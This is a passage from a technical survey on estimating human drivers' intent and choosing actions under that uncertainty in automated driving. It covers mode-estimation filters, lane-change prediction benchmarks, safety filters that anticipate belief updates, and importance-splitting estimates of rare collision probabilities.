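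An ordinary IMM filter cannot do this, because its Kalman filters need inputs that are either known or random with a known distribution. Yong and colleagues replace the Kalman filters with filters that use one part of the measurements to estimate the unknown inputs and the rest to correct the state. An unrestricted input can explain any value of a measurement that depends directly on it, so only the other measurements provide evidence about the mode. They prove that, for the correct mode, the errors in predicting these other measurements are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, which gives the likelihood needed for the Bayesian update.

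In the simulations, the driver of car A either stayed inattentive or became malicious or cautious for a while before returning to inattentive. The method tracked the driver's mode in all three cases. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the published equations differ between modes in more than the driver's behaviour. They leave an unrestricted acceleration in all three modes, and they change how the sensor bias enters the measurements from one mode to the next. A driver's intent has no effect on a sensor, so anyone reusing the example should check which of these differences the filter relies on.

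The switching probabilities in this example suit a filter but not a model of drivers. The inattentive mode has a 0.7 probability of lasting through each 0.01-second step, so it would last a thirtieth of a second on average. Yong and colleagues treat these probabilities as tunable settings. High switching probabilities help the filter detect a change quickly, but in a GSHS used to simulate traffic, they would make drivers switch modes dozens of times a second.

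### When two modes can be told apart

How quickly a filter can identify the true mode depends on how differently the modes distribute the readings. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_q = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{f^*(z)}{f^q(z)}\right],$$

where $f^*$ is the density of the readings under the true mode, $f^q$ is their density under mode $q$, and the average is over readings from the true mode. It is zero if the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(m_1-m_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

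In the example with EL, the divergence is 3.125, so a typical reading of a car that is changing lane multiplies the odds of a lane change by $e^{3.125}$, or about 23. If the car changed lane at a mean sideways speed of only 0.1 metres per second, the divergence would be 0.125 and the factor 1.13. Raising the probability of a lane change from 0.10 to 0.90 means multiplying the odds by 81. Ignoring switching, that takes about two readings in the first case and 35 in the second. At ten readings a second, 35 readings take 3.5 seconds, which is longer than ER has before a collision.

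Yong and colleagues prove that if the mode never changes, the true mode is on the list and every other mode has a positive divergence from it, then the probability of the true mode converges to 1 on average. If another mode produces exactly the same readings, they prove only that the average probability of the true mode does not fall below its starting value. Two modes can produce the same readings for part of an encounter. For example, a cautious driver and an inattentive one may approach the intersection at the same speed until the cautious one brakes, and no filter can separate them before then unless some other cue differs. A car can sometimes create such a cue by its own actions.

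For modes that switch, the condition compares $D_q - \ln \bar b(q)$ between modes, so a mode that fits the readings less well can still have the lowest value if its predicted probability is high enough. The mode with the lowest value ends up as the most probable. Yong and colleagues state that its probability reaches 1, but this cannot be true if all the switching probabilities are positive, because every prediction gives some probability back to the other modes, as in the example that levelled off at 0.94.

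### From hidden Markov models to two levels of intent

For years, researchers applied these ideas to recorded traffic mainly through the hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state switches at random and each state has its own distribution of observations. Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi (2018) used such models in *How would surround vehicles move?* to classify manoeuvres and predict motion on American-style freeways, using data from vehicle-mounted sensors.

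Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Driving Intention Prediction Method Based on Hidden Markov Model*, used recordings of 3,910 vehicles on a busy seven-lane road at a flyover in Beijing. They trained one hidden Markov model for each of three intents: changing left, changing right and keeping lane. Each trajectory lasted 4.5 seconds, and those of lane-changing vehicles ended as the vehicle crossed the line. The method assigns a new vehicle the intent whose model makes the vehicle's motion most probable.

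Earlier predictions were less accurate. Adding the positions of surrounding vehicles improved early predictions but slightly reduced accuracy in the last 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues attribute the reduction to training runs that had not converged with so many inputs. Picking the highest likelihood also treats all three intents as equally common. Most drivers are keeping their lane at any given moment, so on the road this rule would predict too many lane changes. The Bayesian update avoids the problem by including the predicted probability of each mode.

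A single model for each intent can also go wrong when there are several ways to carry it out. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, therefore keep a belief on two levels. The upper level holds a probability $\pi_i$ for each intent, such as yielding or merging aggressively. The lower level holds weights $w_{i,k}$ for the ways of carrying out intent $i$, such as braking gently or suddenly. If $\ell_{i,k}$ is the likelihood of the latest observation for one of these ways, the update is

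$$L_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\ell_{i,k}, \qquad \pi_i' = \frac{\pi_i L_i}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j}, \qquad w_{i,k}' = \frac{w_{i,k}\,\ell_{i,k}}{L_i}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car assigns equal probability to another driver yielding or continuing, and expects a yielding driver to brake gently with probability 0.8 and suddenly with probability 0.2. The driver then brakes hard. The likelihood of this observation is 0.1 for gentle braking, 2.0 for sudden braking and 0.3 for continuing. The likelihood for yielding is therefore $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.48$, so the probability of yielding rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the probability that a yielding driver is braking suddenly rises from 0.20 to 0.83. A model that represented yielding only as gentle braking would have lowered the probability of yielding to 0.25, even though the driver was slowing down.

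Chakravarty and colleagues tested the scheme as part of a motion planner, in 500 simulated runs of a lane merge and 500 of an intersection without signals. The car completed the manoeuvre safely in 96% of the merges and 94% of the crossings. The best of three other planners, which used a single level of intents, achieved 92% and 88%. These figures measure driving success, not how accurately the car identified intent. The planners also differed in how they handled risk and tried to influence other drivers, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the second level. The simulated human drivers responded predictably. Some of the remaining failures occurred in dense, very fast traffic, where the car sometimes failed to recognise an aggressive driver.

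### Accuracy and lead time on recorded traffic

Most current methods train a neural network on recordings of real traffic and test it on vehicles it was not trained on. Many use the NGSIM recordings of two American highways, I-80 and US-101, or German recordings made from drones. According to *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), the German highD set covers about 110,500 vehicles on straight stretches of highway and locates them to within ten centimetres. A companion set, exiD, covers about 69,000 vehicles near on-ramps and off-ramps.

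Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, jointly predict the intents of up to six neighbouring vehicles. Their network represents the vehicles as nodes of a graph and uses three seconds of observations. It assigned the right intent to 90.1% of vehicles on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101, compared with 71.2% and 72.2% for a hidden Markov model combined with an older type of classifier. Most errors were lane changes misclassified as lane keeping, so the network rarely got the direction of a lane change wrong.

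Asamoah and colleagues also measured how the results depend on lead time. The table gives F1 scores for US-101. The F1 score combines the share of predicted lane changes that happened with the share of real lane changes that the method predicted, and a perfect score is 100.

| Time before the lane change begins | Graph network, left / right | Hidden Markov model and classifier, left / right |
|---|---|---|
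| 3 s | 92.3 / 89.7 | 82.1 / 80.2 |
| 2 s | 95.1 / 92.9 | 85.3 / 83.5 |
| 1 s | 97.2 / 94.6 | 88.7 / 86.8 |
| 0 s | 98.6 / 96.2 | 91.8 / 89.6 |

Scores this high three seconds ahead are consistent with the preparation phase that Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy measured in their simulator. The scores would be lower for EL, which has no such phase.

Lead times from different studies are not always comparable. Asamoah and colleagues count back from the start of the lane change, while other studies count back from when the car's centre crosses the lane line. EL takes about five seconds to reach the line, so a prediction four seconds before the crossing would come about one second after EL had begun to move. Accuracy also depends on the inputs. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) obtained between 82.8% and 96.7% on highD with different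 sets of measurements.

A model trained in one country can also do worse in another. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to use one second of observed motion to predict lane changes up to four seconds before the car crosses the line.

| Training data | Accuracy on German data | Accuracy on Hong Kong data |
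|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The German-trained network lost 13.5 percentage points in Hong Kong, and training on local data recovered only 3.7 of them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the Hong Kong data being harder to predict or less suited to the network's design, rather than from training on another country's data. Differences in speed did not explain the gap, which remained when De Cristofaro and colleagues used only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second. Training on both datasets worked about as well in each place as training on local data alone, so a manufacturer may not need a separate model for every region.

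Some recent work still uses recursive filtering. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) treats the driver's intent as a hidden state at every frame of the highD recordings and uses a Bayesian filter to predict the manoeuvre one to six seconds ahead. Such a filter fits into a GSHS more easily than a network that classifies each stretch of motion separately, because it updates its previous estimate at each step.

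### How inference fails

A filter compares only the intents on its list, so a high probability shows just that an intent fits better than the others listed. Yong and colleagues prove that if the true mode is missing from the list and never changes, the probability of the mode closest to it, as measured by the divergence, converges to 1 on average. Suppose EL moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second to leave room for a lorry, without intending to change lane. This speed is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so a filter without switching would become practically certain of a lane change.

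A modeller can detect the problem from the prediction errors, which average zero for a correct mode. Here the lane-changing mode would overestimate the speed by 0.2 metres per second every time. The modeller can test for such persistent errors or add a mode called "other" that allows a wide spread of readings. This mode gains probability when no specific intent fits.

Training data can also leave out an intent. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* excluded vehicles that changed lane both to the left and to the right within the prediction period, so that every example had a clear direction. This would exclude a car that crosses the line and then turns back, as ER might. A network trained on the remaining examples would have no way to recognise an abandoned lane change.

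Overconfidence often comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. The highD recordings have 25 frames a second, and a car's sideways speed hardly changes from one frame to the next. If an error in measuring the speed also persists, consecutive frames are nearly copies of one another. A filter without switching that treated fifteen frames at 0.3 metres per second as independent would raise the probability of a lane change from 0.10 to over 0.999 in 0.6 seconds, although a single reading justifies only 0.17. Using fewer readings, or giving the likelihood a wider spread, reduces the overconfidence.

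The mix of examples in the training data is another cause. In the comparison of Germany and Hong Kong, half of the examples were lane changes, far more than on a real road. Suppose a network trained on such data gives a probability of 0.80 for a lane change, but only 2% of four-second periods on the road contain one. The network's odds of 4 to 1 must then be multiplied by 0.02/0.98, which lowers the probability to about 0.075. Without this correction, ER would keep giving up lane changes because of cars that were staying in their lanes.

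A filter can also be slow to detect that a driver has changed their mind. Suppose EL has kept its lane for a long time, with readings of 0, and then starts to move sideways at 0.3 metres per second. With a switching probability of 0.05 per step, a lane change becomes more likely than not after four readings. With a probability of 0.001, this takes ten readings. If the filter allows no switching, it takes a hundred readings of 0.3 to offset twenty readings of 0.

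A high switching probability can also cause false alarms. At 0.05, a single stray reading of 0.5 from a car keeping its lane raises the probability of a lane change above one half. Given the assumed measurement error, a reading that high would occur about once every 16 seconds at ten readings a second. With a switching probability of 0.001, the same reading would raise the probability of a lane change only to about 0.02.

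The two-level update by Chakravarty and colleagues has no prediction step, so it does not allow for switching between intents. Unless a programmer adds that step, the probability of an intent that has been unlikely for some time rises slowly. This delay matters most when a driver who seemed to be yielding speeds up. For filters of this kind, Yong and colleagues recommend setting a lower limit on the probability of every mode, so that none becomes too improbable to recover.

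## Choosing an action while intent is uncertain

Once ER has a belief about EL's intent, it still has to choose an action. If ER gives a lane change by EL a probability of 0.4, it can carry on, give up, wait for another reading, or edge towards the line and watch how EL responds. Some methods for choosing ignore the belief, while others predict how it will change.

### A fixed rule

In the lane-change model, EL signals its intent, and ER turns back if the time-to-collision (TTC) is ten seconds or less. For a car that follows another in the same lane, Zaker and colleagues use the standard formula

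$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{follow}} - \ell_{\text{lead}}}{v_{\text{follow}} - v_{\text{lead}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{lead}}$ is the length of the car in front. The formula applies only while the follower is faster. A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 metres per second gives a TTC of four seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the measure to Hayward, who introduced it in 1972, and describes it as the most used of its kind.

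For cars in different lanes, or whose directions differ by more than ten degrees, the TTC is the time ER needs to reach the point where their courses cross. This definition applies to ER and EL because they are in different lanes, even though their directions differ by only about two degrees.

Predictions of this kind go wrong when a car changes its motion. Suppose two cars are driving 20 metres apart, both at 20 metres per second. The gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite. If the front car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the other driver does not react, the cars collide after 2.6 seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that TTC can underestimate risk for this reason. Zaker and colleagues' general formula can include acceleration, but that helps only once the braking has begun.

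Intersections cause a different problem. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) point out that the TTC is often infinite there if the calculation treats each car as a point. Even if the cars' paths cross, two points in constant motion rarely reach the crossing at exactly the same time. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on the TTC alone at urban intersections. ER's version avoids infinite values because it does not require the cars to arrive together.

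For ER and EL, the largest error comes from the width of the cars. When ER detects EL at the shortest awareness range, the TTC is about 5.5 seconds, which is the time until the cars' centres would meet, but the ellipses around the cars touch after only 2.5 seconds. The ten-second threshold is high enough to allow for this error, but a lower one might not be. If the cars start level and at the same moment, the TTC never falls below 5.4 seconds before they collide, so ER would never turn back with a threshold of five seconds.

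A more cautious measure is the earliest time at which the two cars could touch, considering every action each might take. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* computes this time from the sets of positions each vehicle can reach. In one of its examples, a measure of evasive effort based on this time stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

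The best argument for a fixed rule is that an engineer can read it, test it on thousands of cases and predict what the car will do, without a model of how drivers think. Simulation can also estimate the rule's risk, as it did with the collision probabilities for the lane change. Evidence against the rule would include near misses in which the TTC stayed above the threshold, and frequent retreats from cars that would have passed safely.

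### Guarding against every mode still possible

If EL did not signal, ER could list what EL might be doing, eliminate the possibilities that EL's motion rules out, and choose an action that is safe under all the others. This method uses the observations but no probabilities. *Development and experimental validation of a semi-autonomous cooperative active safety system* (Verma and Del Vecchio, 2011) tested it with an automated car and a human-driven car whose paths merge.

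Their human driver is either braking or accelerating, and the automated car cannot observe which. In mode $q$ the driver's speed changes at the rate

$$\dot v = \beta_q + \gamma_q d, \qquad |d| \le 3,$$

where $\beta_q$ is the typical acceleration in that mode, $\gamma_q$ is the standard deviation across test drives, and $d$ can take any value within the limit. For small model cars, the fitted ranges were −0.60 to 0.04 metres per second squared for braking and −0.07 to 0.77 for accelerating. The automated car averages the other car's acceleration over time. An average above 0.04 rules out braking, one below −0.07 rules out accelerating, and anything in between leaves both modes possible.

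The controller then needs the *capture set*, which contains every state from which some permitted behaviour of the driver leads to a collision whatever the automated car does. More throttle always takes the automated car further along its path, so the controller only has to check full braking and full throttle. A state belongs to the capture set if neither would avoid a collision under every permitted behaviour. The controller does not intervene until the car reaches the edge of this set, then applies whichever extreme still avoids a collision. Ruling out a mode shrinks the set, so the car can drive normally for longer.

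Verma and Del Vecchio built a test track six metres square with two circular paths that share a section. The cars were 37.5 centimetres long, and a person drove one of them with a steering wheel and pedals while watching the whole track. Five people drove 99 trial runs to supply the data for the model. Eight others then tried to cause a collision by braking or accelerating as soon as they passed a marked point.

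Just under an hour of driving produced 97 conflicts. The automated car entered the capture set in three of them and collided in one. Verma and Del Vecchio report a success rate of 96.9%, counting all three entries as failures. They attribute the failures to delays in the wireless network. One collision in 97 conflicts is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 5%.

This approach protects against rare intentions as well as common ones, and it needs only limits on behaviour, which are easier to measure than probabilities. Its weakness is that the model excludes switching between braking and accelerating, and the estimator never restores a mode it has discarded. If a driver began to brake and then accelerated, the controller would no longer guard against the acceleration. The experiment did not test this because the drivers were told to commit to one or the other. A single recorded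 case of a driver returning to a discarded mode would show that the guarantee does not hold on the road.

Keeping more modes on the list makes the car drive more cautiously. If EL might change lane at any moment, ER can enter the middle lane only while it would still have time to leave.

### Why acting on the best guess overstates safety

Many systems estimate the other car's mode and then act as if the estimate were certain. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Another driver at a crossing will go first with probability 0.9 and otherwise yield. The automated car can pass behind, pass in front, or stop and wait.

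| Action | Safe if the driver goes first | Safe if the driver yields | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass behind | 99.9% | 50% | 94.9% |
| Pass in front | 50% | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Stop and wait | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A controller that treats the more likely intent as certain passes behind and calculates that this is 99.9% safe, when it is actually 94.9% safe. A controller that accounts for the probability of each intent waits, which is 99.0% safe.

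Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, explain that a safety calculation may overestimate the probability of staying safe if it wrongly assumes that the controller knows the true state. A controller with perfect information could always ignore some of it, so its best achievable safety is at least as high as that of a controller with noisy measurements. Assuming perfect information therefore gives an upper limit on the safety probability, whereas a safety case needs a lower one. They also note that earlier theoretical work by Verma and Del Vecchio assumes that estimation and control can be separate steps, which is not necessarily optimal for this kind of problem. Guarding against every remaining mode avoids the overstatement of safety that comes from picking one mode, but it may reduce performance.

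Even the full belief about the present state can be too little. The aim is to maximise the probability of staying in a safe set $K$ at every step,

$$P(s_0 \in K,\ s_1 \in K,\ \dots,\ s_N \in K),$$

and a state that looks safe now may have left $K$ and come back. Lesser and Oishi therefore keep a weight $\sigma_k(s)$ that counts only histories that have been safe so far. Up to a constant factor, it changes according to

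$$\sigma_{k+1}(s') \propto L(y_{k+1}\mid s')\int \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\tau(s'\mid s,u)\,\sigma_k(s)\,ds,$$

where $\tau$ gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $u$, and $L$ is the likelihood of the new measurement. The factor $\mathbf{1}_K(s)$, which is one inside $K$ and zero outside, removes the histories that have just failed. The rest is the Bayesian update. Adding a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the system has ever left $K$ has the same effect. The lane-change model already has such a variable, since the mode "collided" has no way out.

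Solving this problem takes a great deal of computing even for tiny systems. *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) gives the example of a single room with a heater. The controller receives the heater's exact on/off state but only a noisy temperature reading, and it must keep the temperature between 17.5 and 22 degrees. With one continuous variable, two modes and 20 time steps, the calculation took about eight hours on an ordinary desktop computer. Each decision then took less than a second. The method is impractical for ER's ten continuous variables, so traffic planners use approximations.

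### Planning against sampled futures

A planner can use the probabilities by simulating many possible futures and choosing the action that does well across them. Parwana, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware MPPI for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, do this with model predictive path integral control (MPPI). The planner starts from its current plan, adds random changes to produce hundreds of alternatives, and simulates each one to find its cost $S_m$. The new plan is an average of the alternatives with weights

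$$w_m = \exp\left(-\frac{S_m - S_{\min}}{\lambda}\right).$$

When $\lambda = 1$, plans with costs of 10, 11 and 15 get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.007, so poor plans have little effect on the new plan. The robot carries out the first step of that plan, then repeats the process.

Each simulation has to include how other agents respond. In this model, an agent steers away from the robot if the robot is within its sensing radius and ignores it otherwise. The agent's position is uncertain, so its mode is too. Parwana and colleagues represent the position by five weighted points. At every step, the program assigns each point a mode based on its distance from the robot and moves it accordingly. The program then replaces the resulting points with five new ones that have the same mean and covariance, because the number of points would otherwise multiply at every step.

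The planner's cost function discourages risk with a term proportional to $1/(\mu - \alpha\sigma)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance to the nearest agent. Setting $\alpha = 1.96$ corresponds to a risk tolerance of 5%, which is far higher than the collision probabilities in the lane-change model. A tolerance of one in a million would need an $\alpha$ of about 4.89 and would depend on the extreme tail of a distribution that five points describe only roughly.

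In simulation, a robot had to pass ten moving agents and two obstacles, planning two seconds ahead. Over 50 runs, the planner that allowed for both modes had the lowest costs and, within the 95% band of the results, no violations of the safety distance. A planner that assumed the agents would never react did worse over time, as did one that switched an agent's mode only when its average position crossed the sensing radius. With both of these planners, the distance to the nearest agent fell to zero. Parwana and colleagues also tried random sampling in place of the five points. With 20 random futures per plan, which took about the same computing time, the robot was not safe enough. With 100, it was safer, but planning was ten times slower and there were still some violations.

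The main advantage is that the robot can take a gap that opens only because others will make room, but relying on them to do so is also the main danger. EL does not react to ER at all, so a planner that expected EL to give way would steer ER into a collision. One could detect this error by comparing how often the model predicts that drivers will make room with how often real drivers do.

When EL's intent is hidden, combining lane keeping and lane changing into a single mean and covariance puts the expected car on the line between the lanes, where neither kind of driver means to stay. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge that large random samples represent such split distributions better. For an unsignalled lane change, simulating each intent separately and weighting the results by the belief in that intent would be safer.

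### Acting to find out

A car can also act to make another driver's intent clearer. As an invented example, suppose ER assigns equal probability to another driver yielding or holding course. If ER edges towards the line, a yielding driver slows down with probability 0.8 and a driver holding course does so with probability 0.1. If the driver slows, the probability of yielding rises to 0.89, and if not, it falls to 0.18. The usual measure of uncertainty is the *entropy*, $H = -\sum_i \pi_i\ln\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of intent $i$. It starts at 0.69 and falls to an average of 0.42 after ER edges forward. If ER waited, the entropy would stay at 0.69 until the driver did something informative.

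Chakravarty and colleagues build this into the planner that uses their two-level belief. The planner minimises the expected entropy after the next observation plus an influence term, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the car's predicted motion and a target pattern of safe, cooperative driving. As printed, the entropy term has a minus sign that would reward uncertainty, so an implementation should reverse it. The printed entropy also gives uncertainty about how an intent would be carried out the same weight for every intent, however unlikely that intent is. The car could therefore act to find out whether a driver would brake gently or suddenly, even when that driver is almost certainly not going to brake.

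A probe can be dangerous, so the planner limits the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst outcomes. In the tests, it simulated 100 futures and averaged the worst five. This detects risks of a few per cent, but a collision that happens once in ten thousand encounters would almost never appear among them.

The benefit was mostly speed. Merging took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the three other planners, and crossing an intersection took 4.1 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 8.0. The car also left smaller gaps when merging, 7.6 metres on average compared with 8.1 to 9.8. Chakravarty and colleagues regard the smaller gaps as deliberate and safe, and the success rates, 96% for merging and 94% for crossing, were the highest of the four planners. But one merge in 25 still failed, which is too many to justify letting a car drive closer to others on a real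 road.

Probing makes most sense when waiting does not help, as when two cars reach an intersection together and neither has priority. In one simulated case, the automated car got the other driver to yield by making small forward movements. But the simulated drivers reacted predictably, whereas a real driver might not notice the movements, or might take them as a challenge and speed up. If trials with human drivers showed that probing often made them speed up, the method would create risk instead of reducing it.

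### Filters that predict what the car will learn

A *safety filter* checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unavoidable accident. Ordinary filters treat uncertainty about other people as fixed, so they guard against every possibility for the whole encounter. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that allows for what the car will learn as the encounter goes on. In the paper's example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider.

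The filter works with the combined state $z = (x, b)$, where $x$ describes the motion of both parties and $b$ is the car's belief. It uses a value function that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{o\,\in\,\hat U(z)} V\big(F(z,u,o)\big)\right\}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the present safety margin, which is negative in a collision, $u$ is the car's action and $o$ the other person's. $F$ gives the next motion and the next belief. $V(z)$ is thus the smallest margin the car can guarantee from now on. The set $\hat U(z)$ contains the actions of every type of person to whom the belief gives at least some minimum probability, such as 0.2. A type that falls below the minimum drops out but returns if its probability recovers, and the calculation takes this possibility into account. (The version in *Deception Game* also requires the car to reach a destination.)

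Hu and colleagues compared four policies, with 1,000 trials each, on a version of the problem small enough to solve accurately on a grid. They then repeated the test with a person who sometimes acted like a type the car had given a probability of only 0.05.

| Policy | Failures | Average time | Failures with the unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
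| Drop unlikely types, guard against the rest | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Guard against every type throughout | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Predict how the belief will change | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

Predicting the belief saved a quarter of the time that full caution took, with no loss of safety, as long as the person's behaviour satisfied what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, nobody acts in a way that only a type with a probability below the minimum could explain. When the person violated this hypothesis, only the policy that ignored the belief altogether had no failures.

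Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studied a larger version with nine possible destinations for the person and 18 variables. Hu used neural networks to approximate the filter because a grid cannot handle that many variables. Hu also trained the simulated person to cause accidents. The person learned to move so that the car's belief stayed close to even, and the car could not tell a pedestrian from a Segway rider in time. In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored the belief, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

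The filter without the belief had surprisingly low safety, given that guarding against everything gave no failures in the small version. The neural network probably approximated that filter badly, so the comparison shows which filter was better after training but not that ignoring the belief is less safe in principle. Few pedestrians would deliberately act like the deceptive opponent, but one who has not decided where to go may look much the same to the car.

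Hu then calculated a guarantee. If $k$ of $N$ simulated encounters end in failure, the true failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, provided that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. With 20,000 encounters, 438 failures and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the certified safety was 97.34%. In 338 of the 438 failures, the person took an action outside the set the filter guarded against.

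Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference would hold up. In 20,000 encounters that began in situations the classifier accepted, there were 107 failures, and the certified safety rose to 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of situations. The guarantee does not cover these, so the car would have to hand over to a human driver or use a more cautious filter, and the overall risk depends on how well the handover or filter works.

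The guarantee holds only for ten-second encounters whose starting situations come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and only for a person who follows the same fixed policy. It also assumes that the car's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is hard to accept for a method meant for people who react to the car. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, but this is based on simulations and is not part of the proof. The method is also hard to extend to very low risks, because certifying a failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 11.5 million simulated encounters without a failure.

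This kind of filter suits situations where full caution would leave the car stuck and the filter's inference is usually right. Developers can check the second condition without waiting for an accident by recording how often people act outside the set of actions the filter was guarding against at the time. In Hu's simulations, actions outside that set had occurred in 101 of the 107 remaining failures.

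## Estimating the probability of a rare collision by simulation

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, runs a model many times and counts the collisions. If $H$ of $n$ independent runs end in a collision, the estimate of the collision probability $\gamma$ is $H/n$, with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{n\gamma}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

Since $n\gamma$ is the expected number of collisions, getting the relative error down to 10% requires about 100 collisions, however rare they are. For ER and EL, the lowest published collision probability is about $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so 100 collisions would take about 185 million runs.

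A program that simulates 1,000 encounters a second would need about two days for 185 million runs, and two more for every new setting. Real driving software is much slower. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial truck, and 2,000 simulated runs took just over 26 hours. At that speed, 185 million runs would take about 277 years. None of the runs ended in a collision, so the collision probability in the tested scenario is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This bound is weak because the software may meet the same situation thousands of times.

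### A product of less rare events

Two cars must come fairly close, then very close, before they collide. Importance splitting estimates the probability of each step separately.

Let $D_1 \supset D_2 \supset \dots \supset D_m = D$ be nested sets of states, where $D$ is the set of collisions, and let $\tau_k$ be the first time a run enters $D_k$. Every state in $D_k$ also belongs to $D_{k-1}$, so $\tau_{k-1} \le \tau_k$. A run that reaches $D_k$ before the end time $T$ has therefore reached $D_{k-1}$ before $T$ as well, and

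$$P(\tau_k < T) = P(\tau_k < T \mid \tau_{k-1} < T)\; P(\tau_{k-1} < T).$$

Applying this repeatedly, from $k = m$ down to the start of the run, gives

$$\gamma = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \gamma_k, \qquad \gamma_k = P(\tau_k < T \mid \tau_{k-1} < T).$$

The product is exact even if a single jump carries a run across several levels, because the run then enters those levels at the same time.

ER and EL both move, so Zaker and colleagues define the levels by the distance between them. They draw six nested ellipses around each car, shrinking in steps of 0.2 from twice the size of the collision ellipse to the collision ellipse itself. A run reaches a level when the two ellipses of that size touch. For cars side by side, this happens when their centres are 4.55, 4.10, 3.64, 3.19, 2.73 and 2.28 metres apart. If all six levels were equally hard to reach, each would need a probability of about 9% ($0.09^6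 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{-7}$), which is high enough to simulate easily.

### Run, count, select, copy

The method that Zaker and colleagues use is an *interacting particle system* with *fixed assignment splitting*. A particle is one simulated run of the whole system. With 100 particles, the program repeats four operations at every level:

1. **Run** each particle until it reaches the next level or time $T$.
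2. **Count** the particles that reached the level. Their share of the total is the estimate of $\gamma_k$.
3. **Select** those particles and discard the others.
4. **Copy** the survivors until there are 100 particles again.

If nine particles survive, each gets eleven places in the new set, which makes 99. The program fills the last place with a survivor chosen at random. The copies start from the same state but draw new random numbers, so their paths soon differ. At the end, the program multiplies the six shares. If no particle reaches some level, the trial's estimate is zero.

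The strong Markov property justifies restarting a run when it reaches a level, as long as the program saves the full joint state.

The shares at different levels depend on one another, since each level starts from the previous level's survivors. Even so, Frédéric Cérou and colleagues proved that for any strong Markov process, with a random method of copying, the product of the shares equals the true probability on average. Leaving out trials that return zero would therefore make the estimate too high.

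Ma and Blom compared four ways to copy. Multinomial resampling draws all the new particles at random from the survivors. Multinomial splitting keeps each survivor once and draws the rest at random. Residual multinomial splitting copies all survivors equally often, as far as possible, and fills the remaining places with random draws in which the same survivor can come up twice. Fixed assignment does the same but never draws a survivor twice. Ma and Blom proved that, for every GSHS,

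$$V_{\text{fixed}} \le V_{\text{residual}} \le V_{\text{splitting}} \le V_{\text{resampling}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the estimated probability.

Random copying adds variance because it may make more copies of survivors that are unlikely to reach the next level. Avoiding it usually reduces the variance only modestly. Suppose ten of 100 particles survive, five with a 2% chance of reaching the next level and five with a 16% chance. Under multinomial resampling, random copying causes about 6% of the variance in the share of particles that reach the next level. Fixed assignment, which gives each survivor exactly ten copies, removes only that 6%.

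That larger part comes from the chance events of each run. If all survivors of a level have the same prospects, the relative error of one trial with $N$ particles is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-\gamma_k}{N\gamma_k}}.$$

With six levels, each with a conditional probability of 9%, and 100 particles, the relative standard error is 78%. Averaging 100 trials reduces it to about 8%. Those trials use 60,000 partial runs in total, while plain simulation would need about 300 million complete runs to be as accurate.

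### Why every level needs a new draw of q

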